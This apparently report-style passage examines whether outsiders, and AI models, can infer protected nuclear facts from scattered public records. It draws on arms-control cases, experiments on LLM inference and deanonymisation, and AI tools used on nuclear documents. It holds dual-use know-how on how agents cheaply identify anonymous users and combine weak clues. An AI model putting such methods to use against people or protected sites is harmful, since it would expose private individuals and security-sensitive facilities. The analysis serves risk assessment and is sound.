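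The specialists' main objection was that China lacked the material for 3,000 warheads. A warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and outsiders had estimated how much of each China had made. Hans Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, calculated that 3,000 warheads would require 9 to 12 tons of plutonium, at 3 to 4 kilograms each. China had about 1.8 tons left after its tests, enough for 450 to 600 warheads if it had used all of it. It also had too little uranium. Kristensen estimated that China had about 240 warheads, because states keep some material in reserve and China had fewer than 180 missiles and aircraft to carry them.

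The tunnels also had a simpler explanation than a large arsenal. James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2011), thought it quite believable that China would dig on this scale to protect a small force. Hui Zhang made the same case in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*. A country that has few warheads and fears losing them all in a first strike has more reason to bury them than a country with thousands. Long tunnels are therefore weak evidence for a large arsenal.

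Karber had supported the number with Chinese blog posts that seemed to draw on a leaked military document. Two critics, Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists and Lewis, traced the posts' sources, and Lewis described what they found in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011). The posts discussed an essay under the name of a Singapore student. The essay copied a 1995 post on Usenet, an early internet forum, by an anonymous writer who signed with the Chinese for "Mark Twain". That writer was speculating about a mathematics professor's summary of an article in a Hong Kong magazine. The professor had mentioned a leaked document by mistake, as the magazine article did not mention one.

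Kulacki went to Hong Kong and searched the magazine issue by issue until he found the article. Its figures appeared to come from a 1986 piece by an American, Bradley Hahn, in the journal *Navy International*. For instance, Hahn had put the arsenal at 44% bombs and 34% strategic missiles, and the magazine gave 40% and 34%. One of the bloggers Karber cited had already noticed the resemblance. The apparently separate Chinese sources were therefore probably all based on one old American estimate, which had passed through a Hong Kong magazine and the internet before being translated back into English. The brewery's press release had similarly looked like three separate clues.

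The satellite work also had problems. The study had identified a valley as a base for long-range missiles, apparently because of a post in an online forum, but Kristensen found that the tunnel entrances and roads there were too narrow for the missile launchers. Kristensen thought the site was probably a munitions depot.

Kulacki made clear in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* that the dispute concerned only the warhead number, which was 10 to 15 times larger than most estimates. Most of the students' material was about the tunnels, and Kristensen called the collection impressive. The students gathered the evidence well but went wrong in drawing a conclusion from it. Karber replied to critics that no one in the arms control community knew the real number either. That was true of the exact figure, but the plutonium estimates still ruled out 3,000. China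 has greatly enlarged its arsenal since 2011, and outside estimates remain far below Karber's upper figure.

### What separated the sound inferences from the unsound

| Case | Outside fact that limited the answer | Check from another source | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 164 centrifuges in 15 stages | Iranian television footage | Reading of the screen confirmed |
| Yongbyon | A running reactor must shed heat | IAEA reports, based on similar images | Close agreement, no access |
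| Kangson | Floor area, which limits the number of centrifuges but not the building's use | Official photographs, six years later | IAEA calls it an enrichment plant, no access |
| Chinese warheads | The amount of plutonium China had made | Kulacki's search for the original source | Specialists reject 3,000 |

In each case, expert knowledge mattered mainly because it let analysts rule out answers. Langner and Glaser knew how cascades work, so only a few arrangements of 164 centrifuges were plausible. Kristensen knew how much plutonium a warhead takes, so he did not need to see inside the tunnels. Kangson stayed in dispute for so long because nothing outsiders could see ruled out either a workshop or an enrichment plant, and experts disagreed about which it was.

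Experience and effort were not enough to produce an accurate estimate either. Karber had a career in defence planning and more documents than any of his critics. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had secret information and still overestimated China's arsenal. In 1984, Kristensen recalls, it projected that China would have 818 warheads by 1994, but the increase did not happen.

The Karber case is the most useful of the four for thinking about AI. A frontier model could do in days much of the translating, sorting and initial image review that took the Georgetown students three years. That part of the project went well. But if the person using the model cannot do the plutonium arithmetic, or does not think to ask for it, more documents may only make a wrong answer look better supported. A good enough model might do the arithmetic unprompted and trace copied claims to their source, and a test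 could measure whether it does.

Publishing their work also let these analysts get help and corrections from others. Lewis could ask readers about a strange object in a photograph, Albright and Heinonen could criticise the Kangson claim in detail, and Karber's critics responded within weeks. Someone planning a theft has to keep their inferences private, so they would not get such corrections.

### The failures that disappear

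Well-known cases make inferences about secret nuclear facilities look more reliable than they are. An analyst who identifies a secret plant gets press coverage and years of citations, but one who examines a suspicious building and finds nothing usually doesn't publish. Suppose analysts make 100 inferences and get 40 right. If half of the correct ones and a tenth of the wrong ones become well known, the public hears of 20 successes and 6 failures, and the method appears to work 77% of the time instead of 40%.

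Failed identifications are mostly missing from the record, but a few leave traces. Albright mentions that one government handed over the names of four supposed North Korean centrifuge plants, all from defectors. Kangsong was not among them, and none of the four became well known. *Possible early North Korean nuclear site found* (Landay, 2016), a Reuters article, reported that Albright's institute said it might have found the site where North Korea began its enrichment work. Four years later Heinonen still described the location of that early facility as unknown. The institute's claim had been neither confirmed nor withdrawn, and had dropped out of the discussion.

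The public record can also make analysts look less accurate than they are, because intelligence agencies do not announce their best inferences, and Karber's mistake became famous partly because it was so large. Analysts can avoid bias in either direction by choosing the set of cases first and then counting every result, as CSIS did when it reported the months in which its heat images did not show activity at Yongbyon. This is feasible for a reactor that analysts can watch month after month, but much harder for claims about secret sites, where the true answer may come years later and from the owner, if it comes at all.

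## Experiments on what language models infer from scattered public text

Arms control analysts choose which sites to write about, and many of their failures are never published. Experimenters can set the questions in advance, know the true answers and count every failure. Researchers have tested language models this way on people, companies and invented targets. None of the experiments described here involved a nuclear facility, so they show how well models combine scattered text in general.

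### Sixteen invented firms

In *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), Al Ameen, an independent researcher in France, invented 16 firms in eight pairs of rivals. Each firm had a full set of private facts and a public record covering 18 months. A bank of 128 questions covered what a rival or an investor would like to know, such as who controls the firm, whether it is about to raise money and how many months its cash will last. Some questions had no settled answer for some firms, which left 1,842 answers to score.

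Six systems were tested on the questions. Two were versions of an analyser that Al Ameen built from rules and statistics, one of which also used a small neural network to mark relevant passages. The other four were language models: Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Mistral Medium 3.5. Each language model received a firm's whole public record at once and was instructed to answer only from that record, quote the passages it relied on, and reply "undetermined" if the evidence was insufficient. None of the four was among the strongest models available in September 2026, so a frontier model would probably have interpreted the records better.

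### One score, three causes

Testers usually score such a reader by comparing its answers with the truth. Al Ameen shows that this score mixes up three things:

accuracy = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guessing

The last term is the share of all the questions that the model got right by lucky guesses. For the model that answered 9 of the 20 questions about the brewery, the formula gives 40% × 75% + 15% = 45%.

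Two very different records can produce the same score. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions about each of two breweries, one with an open public record and the other with a guarded one.

| | Open record | Guarded record |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the record answers | 60 | 10 |
| Of those, questions the reader gets right | 30 | 10 |
| Lucky guesses on the other questions | 5 | 25 |
| Formula | 60% × 50% + 5% | 10% × 100% + 25% |
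| Score | 35% | 35% |

The first brewery has published most of what its owners wanted to keep private, and a better reader could raise the score to 65% without any new documents. At the second brewery, the reader has already extracted everything the documents reveal, and withdrawing them all would lower the score by at most ten points. A tester who saw only the two scores would give both owners the same advice.

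This scoring also rewards guessing. A reader that gives no answer when the record doesn't contain one loses the 25 points available by luck at the second brewery, although not answering is more honest.

### What the six readers got right

For 56 of the 128 questions, or 44%, no reader gave a correct answer about any of the 16 firms. On 19 of those questions, no reader tried to answer. These included total debt, the target of a planned acquisition and the remaining months of cash, which firms rarely publish. The records left at most 56 questions unanswered, because all six readers could have missed something. The number fell from 61 to 56 when Al Ameen added the latest reader, and a frontier model might lower it further.

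A program that read nothing and always gave the most common answer to each question was right on 479 of 1,842 questions (26%). Al Ameen's full analyser, which falls back on that guess when it has no evidence, got 512 right, but it had labelled 465 of those answers as guesses. In 359 of the 465, the guess was "no". Most firms are not about to be bought, and firms don't announce that nobody is buying them, so "no" was correct even though the record contained no evidence for it.

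The language models scored lower than the blind guess because they often declined to answer. The table gives their results, with the last column taken from a separate test described below.

| Model | Answers attempted | Correct | Share right among answers with exact quotations | Correct quoted answers that the quotation establishes | Plainly stated facts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 55 | 73% | 65% | 58% |
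| Llama 3.1 8B | 345 | 185 | 56% | 3% | 62% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 508 | 212 | 50% | 27% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 307 | 148 | 49% | 30% | 51% |

Answers that came with an exact quotation, which many readers would trust, were right 49% to 73% of the time, excluding cases the scoring program could not decide. Even when an answer was right, the quotation often had little to do with it. A judge who had not seen the true answers checked whether each quotation established its answer, and found that it did for 3 of 98 correct answers from Llama. One quotation, offered as support for the claim that no funding round was in preparation, was about last year's accounts.

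Al Ameen's explanation is that a language model produces its answer and its citation together, and nothing in that process ensures that the answer follows from the quoted text. Al Ameen also says guessing accounts for most of every model's score. The audit supports the claim about guessing for three of the four models but not for Gemini, whose quotations established most of its few correct answers.

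Models also claimed to find evidence of events that were not happening. On the 359 questions where "no" was the right answer, Mistral supported 40 wrong answers and 32 right ones with exact quotations. Gemma did so for 26 wrong answers and 5 right ones. In the wrong answers, the models had read too much into the sentences they quoted. Someone looking for a hidden acquisition or other secret would have found these answers more interesting than a plain "no".

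### When the answer is in the record

To measure reading accuracy more directly, Al Ameen also supplemented the firms' records with articles that plainly stated 235 answers. The models found between 51% and 73% of these answers. The analyser found 80%, but Al Ameen had tuned it on those same articles. When another model wrote up the facts in new wording, the unchanged analyser found 16%.

In a further test, the record included 64 columns and interviews that stated 363 facts in ordinary prose. The four models together cited much better evidence than before. The quotation established the answer in 90% of Gemini's correct quoted answers, up from 65%, and in 48% of Llama's, up from 3%. The models had not changed between the two tests, so a model's apparent skill depends partly on whether people have published the answer.

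Reading all 16 records cost between 3 cents and $2.73, depending on the model.

### Replacing a fact with a vaguer one

Owners of a record can delete a revealing sentence or make it less precise. In one of Al Ameen's articles, a firm's board of directors had final approval over major decisions. The edited version attributed that power to the firm's "senior governance", which was still true.

The test covered the 188 stated facts that the analyser had found. Before editing, the four models found between 114 and 158 of them. After the edits, three models found none, and Llama found one that it had missed before. Two of the 188 edits were deletions, because the analyser mistakenly still reported those facts after the rewording. Deleting every revealing sentence worked equally well, but it changed 21,111 characters, compared with 12,612 for rewording, and left gaps that a reader may notice. Adding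 harmless true sentences around the facts hid none of them.

This is encouraging for anyone who has to publish a document and protect something in it, but Al Ameen calls it an easy case. Each fact appeared in only one place, so editing that place was bound to remove it. In a separate test on invented people, each fact appeared in two independent records, and the analyser could still recover all 32 facts after one of the two was deleted. Facts that pass from an applicant's filing into a regulator's review and then into the newspapers are more like those in the second test, and the owner usually controls only the first copy.

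Rewording can also leave clues in the surrounding text. One unchanged sentence let the models work out roughly what a firm had hidden about its hiring. A change may itself attract attention. Al Ameen describes how investors estimated a retailer's sales from its consecutive order numbers. When the retailer began to skip numbers, the investors detected it from their timed counts.

### Working out who wrote something

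Most research on inference from public text concerns private individuals. In 2024 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer personal attributes from what people post online. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how people try to prevent such inferences, lists location, age, income and sex among the attributes that models can infer from text, and notes that newer models do the same with images. It also reports that people who try to remove revealing details from their own messages often don't fully succeed because the work is tedious.

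The subject received little attention for years. According to Northeastern University's *The five crucial ways LLMs can endanger your privacy*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li reviewed more than 1,300 conference papers on language models and privacy and found that 92% dealt with models memorising or leaking data. Li thinks the more dangerous problem may be that people without technical skills can now collect and combine information about someone.

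Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest published test of that ability in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model wrote a profile of each user from their posts and removed names, handles and links. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

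The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name in nearly all the other cases, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified 25% to 52% of the users, and 72% to 90% of the names it gave were right. The researchers did not publish the agent or its exact instructions, to avoid enabling misuse.

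They also ran a more controlled test, in which the program chose from a fixed list of LinkedIn profiles and they could set how cautious it should be. When they set it so that 99% of the names it gave were correct, it identified 45.1% of the Hacker News users. An older method that used no language model identified 0.1%. Most of the gain came from the last stage, in which a model compared the leading candidates and reasoned about which one fitted. Without that stage, the program identified 4.4%. On a harder task, linking accounts of the same person across film discussion groups on Reddit, the figure was 2.8%, compared with zero for the older method.

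People who link their forum account to LinkedIn are not trying hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say their targets were easier to identify than the average anonymous user. In most of the controlled tests, every person on one side also had a match on the other, which someone running a real search cannot assume. If the right person is often missing from the list, many of the names a program offers will be wrong, just as a low base rate weakened the brewery clues. The researchers think their figures may overstate how many people a real search would identify, but they expect the rate of wrong names to carry over.

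Like Staab and colleagues before them, they conclude that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also recognise. But the models are cheaper. Forum users were safe in practice because nobody would spend hours investigating them, and a search that costs a few dollars removes that protection. The nuclear experts who met in 2025 made a similar point about archives that few would-be attackers had time to read.

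### How much each clue contributes

A model might infer a fact correctly by finding one giveaway post or guessing well, so a high success rate does not show that it combined clues. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with a system that records which posts led to each inference about a user's age, income or occupation. Removing those posts and running the inference again reduced success much more than removing the same number of random posts. This drop is better evidence than a quotation the model supplies with its answer, because it shows that the answer depended on those posts. The method also identifies the few posts a user would need to edit.

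*What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) introduces a benchmark for clues that are weak individually but add up across a person's posts. Earlier benchmarks mostly used single posts. The simulated investigator may read all of a user's public posts and use web search and image tools, but no private data. This design resembles the mosaic effect more closely than a single-post test could.

In other studies, it is easy to mistake finding a fact for deriving it. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), models with web access received only a username and gave the person's demographic details with moderate to high accuracy. Such a model can open the profile behind the username, which threatens privacy but shows little about whether the model can draw a conclusion that no page states.

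### Facts left out of the training data

A model may also combine clues during training. AI developers could remove every document that states a dangerous fact and still leave hints to it in hundreds of others. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could recover a fact from such hints.

"Connecting the Dots" describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, on statements of the distance between well-known cities and a hidden city identified only by a label such as "City 50337". There were five hidden cities, with about 5,000 statements for each. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement would reveal the hidden city, and added small errors to the distances. When they then asked what City 50337 was, or what people ate there, the models gave the right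 answer (Paris, in one case) more often than chance. The questions did not include the distances, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

Four other tasks worked in a similar way. In one, a model learned from individual coin flips that a coin was biased and could state the odds. In another, it learned a mathematical function from pairs of numbers and could write down its definition. GPT-4, the stronger model, did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks that both attempted. But the results were unreliable, and the models never learned some of the functions.

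The experiment was also easier than inferring a protected fact in two respects. Thousands of statements pointed to each hidden city, while a protected fact might leave only a handful of traces. And the models already had plenty of information about Paris, so they only needed to match the distances to a place they could already describe, which would not be possible for a fact that nobody has published.

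Later work has extended the result. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts stated in earlier training data to interpret examples they meet later. It also describes experiments in which models could describe a behaviour they had learned in training, although nobody had described it to them. In others, models learned more from sources that had proved reliable than from unreliable ones. That would help a model work through contradictory records, but none of these experiments concerns secrets about a real site.

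### How often current models guess

Al Ameen's models could decline to answer. Whether a model does so in ordinary use varies greatly between developers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it answered wrongly, partially or not at all.

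In late 2026, Artificial Analysis reported this rate as 4% for one Google model and 59% for an OpenAI model. The two OpenAI figures come from its report *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 comes from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Wrong answers as a share of questions it did not get right |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
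| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Rates have fallen a long way in a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the benchmark's first ranking in November 2025 with a rate of 88% (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, but Artificial Analysis removed easy questions from the benchmark in October, so the increase does not show that OpenAI's models got worse.

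A model that guesses at a rate of 59% does not necessarily get 59% of its answers wrong, because that share depends on how many answers it knows.

| Out of 100 questions, the model has the answer to | Share of its answers that are wrong, guessing at 59% | Share of its answers that are wrong, guessing at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 24% | 2% |
| 10 | 84% | 26% |

On familiar subjects, the first model is wrong about a quarter of the time. On a subject where it has few answers, five out of six of its replies are false, even though its tendency to guess is the same. On that subject, even the cautious model is wrong about a quarter of the time. Questions about protected facts are likely to resemble those in the second row, since officials have tried to keep the answers out of the public record.

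The benchmark tests what a model can recall, and a model that searches the web or reads a stack of documents may guess less. Instructions also reduce guessing. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was told to answer only from the record, it attempted just 98 of Al Ameen's 1,842 questions, but it also missed 42% of the facts that the added articles plainly stated.

### From people and firms to a nuclear facility

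The identification experiments produced the most striking numbers but are probably the weakest guide to nuclear facilities. Every forum user whom the agent named had a public page under their real name, so the agent had to connect two sets of published information. The nearest nuclear equivalent is recognizing that two documents by different authors describe the same building, which a model could probably do well. But a fact that the operator has withheld has no public page for the model to find.

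Al Ameen's firms are a closer comparison, because their owners also withheld what outsiders most wanted. If nuclear records are similar, they don't contain answers to many of the questions an attacker would ask. But the invented firms had 18 months of public records, while a power station may have 50 years of them, which officials released under changing rules. No one has published an estimate of the leakage rate for protected nuclear facts, which could be lower than for the firms because officials screen documents for security, or higher because there are so many documents.

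The share of lucky guesses would also differ for nuclear sites. When Al Ameen repeated the exercise with 16 invented people, the most common answer was right 53% of the time, against 26% for the firms, although the two sets of questions were not matched. The people were more alike than the firms, at least on the questions Al Ameen asked. Nuclear sites that share a design or follow the same published guidance may also be alike, in which case a model that describes common practice would often be right about a particular site. Removing documents would not prevent this. An engineer with a textbook could make the same guesses, so a test has to subtract them before attributing correct answers to the records or the model. At an unusual site, the same guess would be wrong but sound just as confident.

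Technical answers can also contain an error that quotations do not catch, in which the analyser reads a figure correctly but applies it to the wrong thing. In one of Al Ameen's tests, 8 of the analyser's 13 wrong answers gave the size of one team as the size of the whole firm. Engineering documents contain many figures that apply only to one unit, one design stage or one operating condition. A specialist would check which one a figure describes, but a novice might not.

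Old information causes similar errors. Al Ameen also ran the analyser on the public record of a real company, Apple. The analyser mistook the number of Apple II computers in use for Apple's current number of paying customers, although the Apple II is a product from the 1970s and 1980s. A frontier model would be unlikely to make that mistake about Apple, because so much has been written about the company since. It would have less information for correcting an old description of a little-known building. None of these experiments tested models on records that had gone out of date without being corrected.

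Averages can also mislead the people responsible for protecting sites. The agent that identified 67% of forum users gave no answer for most of the rest, so its user received a list of the people who were easiest to identify. If models could do anything similar with facilities, a low average leakage rate would not mean that the few sites with the most revealing records were safe, and a regulator would need to look at those sites individually.

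Scoring these experiments requires known answers. Al Ameen wrote the firms' secrets, and the forum users had published their own names. Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent without an answer key, on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent named 11 of 33 scientists. The researchers checked each name by hand, comparing the interviews with the scientists' published work. They judged 9 names to be right and found that 2 conflicted with the interview, but they could not establish the true rate of correct identifications. To score inferences about a nuclear site, a researcher would need the operator's answers or an invented facility.

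## How AI is already used on nuclear documents and satellite images

Engineers at nuclear plants already ask AI models about their own sites, and unlike outsiders, they can check the answers. The tools are meant to save time on paperwork, not to infer withheld information. But they read the same kind of records that worried the experts who met in 2025, so their successes and failures give some idea of how well an outsider's model would work.

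### Searching the regulator's archive

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civil reactors, keeps its official records in its ADAMS database. The database holds more than 3 million documents, roughly 53 million pages, covering every US reactor since 1980, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. Atomic Canyon, a California start-up, trained the FERMI family of models on the database's public documents, using the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer.

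The FERMI models turn each passage of text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an engineer types a question, the software converts it the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. In the brewery's files, a search for "night shift" could bring up "staff wanted from ten until six", although they share no words. The FERMI models don't generate text, but a second model can then write an answer from the passages. Richard Klafter, Atomic Canyon's head of engineering, says the company built the search model first because language models make things up when they receive the wrong content.

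Atomic Canyon's first customer was Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear power plant. The plant's staff spend around 15,000 hours a year looking for documents, equivalent to seven or eight full-time jobs. Atomic Canyon had tried commercial AI models, but they had trouble with nuclear jargon. Those models predate the current frontier models, which may no longer have this problem.

In September 2024 Atomic Canyon reported that its model put the correct document among the first ten results about 98% of the time. This figure covers only questions that the archive answers, because calculating it requires knowing which document is correct. The software also returns ten results for questions that the archive doesn't answer.

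Searching by similarity is also better suited to finding a fact than to deriving one. One of the clues to the brewery's night shift was a change in the bus timetable, and a timetable has little in common with the words "night shift". An agent can run other searches, but it would have to know to look for bus timetables, and the 98% figure doesn't measure whether it would.

Diablo Canyon's own databases contain about 2 billion pages, nearly 40 times as many as the NRC's archive holds on all the country's reactors. Page counts are a crude measure, because a plant keeps copies and routine logs not worth hiding, and one revealing page can matter more than many routine ones. Still, even with a perfect model, an outsider could read only a small fraction of what the operator's staff can.

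### The regulator's chatbot

NRC staff have had their own chatbot, SimplifAI, since August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes versions for staff who review requests to run an existing reactor at higher power. These versions come with a chosen set of documents and ready-made prompts, so a reviewer can trace each answer to its source. This leaves the model little room to make the inferences that the mosaic effect requires.

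The agency has deliberately moved slowly. It has tested other models from OpenAI and Google, but only on public data. Its inventory of AI uses had four entries in early 2026, when the US health department listed nearly 450, although Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said the agency had grouped many uses together. The inventory, called the *SI Use Case Inventory* (SI stands for "super intelligence", now the federal government's term for AI), covers only non-classified and non-sensitive uses, so it would not show any use of AI on security plans.

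Meanwhile, the NRC is making its public archive easier for software to read. According to NRC slides, its plans for 2026 included more curated data sets for outside users and, by the end of October, a new public search with an interface that gives programs the full text of documents. These changes will help licence applicants, safety researchers and campaigners, but also anyone else who wants to run a model over the archive, and the NRC cannot easily tell these users apart.

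### Who may ask what

In August 2026 Atomic Canyon opened a larger tool, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), to commercial plants that belong to three industry organisations: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. Atomic Canyon (2026) says that NIVA's answers cite the records they come from. One part answers questions using NRC guidance, industry standards and EPRI's technical reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Another searches accounts of past events at plants. A third, for troubleshooting, is still in development.

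| Tool | Who may use it | What it draws on | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERMI models | Anyone, because the models are open-source | Training on public NRC records | Find relevant passages |
| Neutron Enterprise | Staff of a company that installs it | NRC records and the company's own | Searches both collections |
| NIVA | Plants in the three industry organisations | NRC guidance and proprietary industry material | Answers questions and cites records |
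| SimplifAI | NRC staff | NRC documents | Answers questions and drafts text |

The restrictions apply to the documents rather than to the ability to search them. Anyone can download the FERMI models, but Neutron Enterprise, the version that reads a plant's internal records, runs behind the company's firewall. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, calls NIVA "federated", which usually means that each organisation keeps control of its own data. Austin also warns that every screenshot in the slides shows unverified output.

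Firewalls matter more for these tools than for a public chatbot because an employee may not have to infer a protected fact. If the company's internal records state it and the tool can read them, the employee can get it by asking. The tool might also combine documents that the employee was allowed to see only separately. An attacker with a colleague's password could do the same, so these tools may help a dishonest insider more than frontier models help outsiders. The published descriptions are too general to show how well each tool enforces permissions.

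### Fourteen teams in one day

Oak Ridge has also tried general-purpose models on nuclear research. On 1 May 2025, fourteen teams at the laboratory each spent the day working on a fission or fusion problem with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

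The models were good at the early stages of research. They summarised literature, pointed out missing experiments and planned how to link several simulation programs. They gave one team a complete experimental programme with a budget, and gave another a ranking of five candidate materials for fusion reactors.

Details were wrong much more often. Some teams found incorrect values for physical quantities, and others found bad citations. A team studying how to raise the power of a pressurised water reactor got a sensible outline but no working input for the export-controlled software the job needs. The corrosion team's review missed the most advanced studies, which were behind paywalls. Another team asked for microscope images of defects in one type of stainless steel and got pictures that looked realistic, but could not tell whether they were specific to that steel.

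One result came fairly close to the mosaic effect. A team working on medical isotopes found that a model had correctly identified, from dispersed sources, what the High Flux Isotope Reactor can produce. The reactor is at Oak Ridge, so the laboratory there could check the answer. But Oak Ridge is open about the isotopes it makes, so the model was gathering facts that the laboratory had published. It did this well, although the team also found its responses too general and missing the latest research. This is one success, and there is no count of the questions the model got wrong.

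Almeldein and colleagues credit the successes to experts who knew what to ask, so the workshop provides little evidence about what a novice could do. They also call the lack of access to in-house nuclear data the most significant limitation across the projects. Several teams prompted the models at length and still could not get working input for restricted software, which is mildly reassuring for anyone guarding such data. It is less reassuring now, because the teams had one day and used models far weaker than those of late 2026.

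### Drafting licence documents

Companies now use AI to write nuclear documents as well as search them. TerraPower, which is building a reactor in Wyoming, uses AI to check its designs and help with its permits. In a 2026 test, two national laboratories, Microsoft and the start-up Everstar used a tool called Gordian to convert a long safety document into the format that a commercial licence requires. The tool took a day instead of the usual four to six weeks and flagged missing information, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S. Leverages AI to Make Nuclear Licensing More Accurate and Efficient*. A specialist then judged that the result met professional standards.

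The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that using AI to write licence applications misunderstands their purpose. It says an application exists to make the applicant understand and control the plant's hazards, and that the text only records that understanding. A language model can produce text that looks compliant but contains small errors and omissions. The institute doesn't regard these as harmless, because minor equipment failures at Three Mile Island in 1979 grew into a partial meltdown. It adds that reviewers tend to trust machine output, and that a review careful enough to overcome this habit would probably take longer than writing the document without AI.

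Supporters of the tools reply that experts make the final decision. Stephen Streiffer, Oak Ridge's director, told Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) that people still perform the final validation. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory estimated in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that AI gets a user "between 70 and 90% of the way there", after which the expert has to examine the result and is responsible for it. The NRC now trains its staff to check and challenge what AI produces, its chief AI officer said in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*.

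The reply only works if experts catch the errors, which the institute doubts. Some of its evidence is out of date, including a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and a study in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. Its point about reviewers has held up better. It cites NASA researchers who searched the literature and found no study of how automation affects the people supervising it in this kind of work. The Gordian test doesn't settle whether reviewers catch errors, because the tool was reformatting a document that experts had already written, and one specialist's approval doesn't reveal what the specialist missed. Someone could test this by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

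If licence reviewers miss subtle errors, a novice using a model to infer a protected fact would miss more, because the novice could not consult the original document or the engineers who wrote it.

The institute also objects to the data these tools use. Microsoft has said that AI for licensing needs "real-time and project specific data" as well as old licences, which the institute takes to mean that operators would have to hand over secrets. It warns that a model trained on sensitive data could reveal that data in response to clever questions. The FERMI models avoid this risk because Atomic Canyon trained them on public records, but a model trained on a plant's internal files would not. An attacker could get such a model to recall a protected fact instead of inferring it through the mosaic effect.

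### Satellite images and the shortage of examples

Analysts looking for secret nuclear sites can use AI to sort satellite images, but they have few examples to train it on. The AI learns from images that people have labelled. There are millions of labelled pictures of common subjects such as cats, but the world has perhaps a few dozen known enrichment plants, and some of their owners tried to disguise them.

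Taking more photographs does not help much, because a thousand images of 30 plants are still only 30 examples. If a developer trains a program on some images of a plant and tests it on others, the program may recognise the place instead of the type of building, and its score will be too high. A fair test uses only plants that the program has never seen, but there are so few of these that the score is very imprecise. If a program recognises nine out of ten new plants, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

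Labels can also be wrong. In 2018 a developer could not have known whether to label Kangson an enrichment plant or a workshop, and a program trained on either label would have repeated the developer's guess along with a numerical score.

The hardest problem is that secret plants are rare. Suppose a region has 10,000 industrial buildings, two of which are enrichment plants, and a program detects 90% of enrichment plants but wrongly flags 1% of other buildings. It would flag about 100 ordinary buildings and at most two enrichment plants.

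| | Buildings | Flagged by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | 2 | about 2 |
| Other buildings | 9,998 | about 100 |

The program classifies about 99% of the buildings correctly, but only about one in 50 of those it flags is an enrichment plant. It is still useful because an analyst can check 102 buildings more easily than 10,000, though the analyst still has to determine which of them are enrichment plants.

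Watching a known site is easier because each clear image, such as one of the river at Yongbyon, adds an observation. But the CSIS comparison of thermal images covered only 27 months, which provides a small and uncertain set of examples for training a program.

Language models have less trouble with text because they have already learned from so much of it. They can translate and sort foreign reports without anyone first labeling thousands of examples. That helps an analyst decide what to read, but sorting would not have filtered out Karber's misleading Chinese sources, because they were on the right subject.

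### What misuse reports can catch

None of this shows whether anyone has tried to use AI to infer a protected nuclear fact. AI companies look for misuse on their own services and publish some of what they find, but they are poorly placed to detect this kind. Someone who asks a model to explain old licensing documents looks much like an engineer, a student or a neighbour preparing an objection, and may be one of them. Each question can be harmless on its own, with only the whole series showing what the person is after. The person could also spread the questions over several accounts or companies, or run an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company sees the questions.

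## Rules for withholding records that reveal more together than apart

AI companies can rarely tell who is piecing public records together, but governments decide which of their records become public. American officials have argued since the 1950s about collections of records that are more sensitive than the individual records. Most of the problems they faced have become harder now that machines can read the records.

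### Classifying a collection

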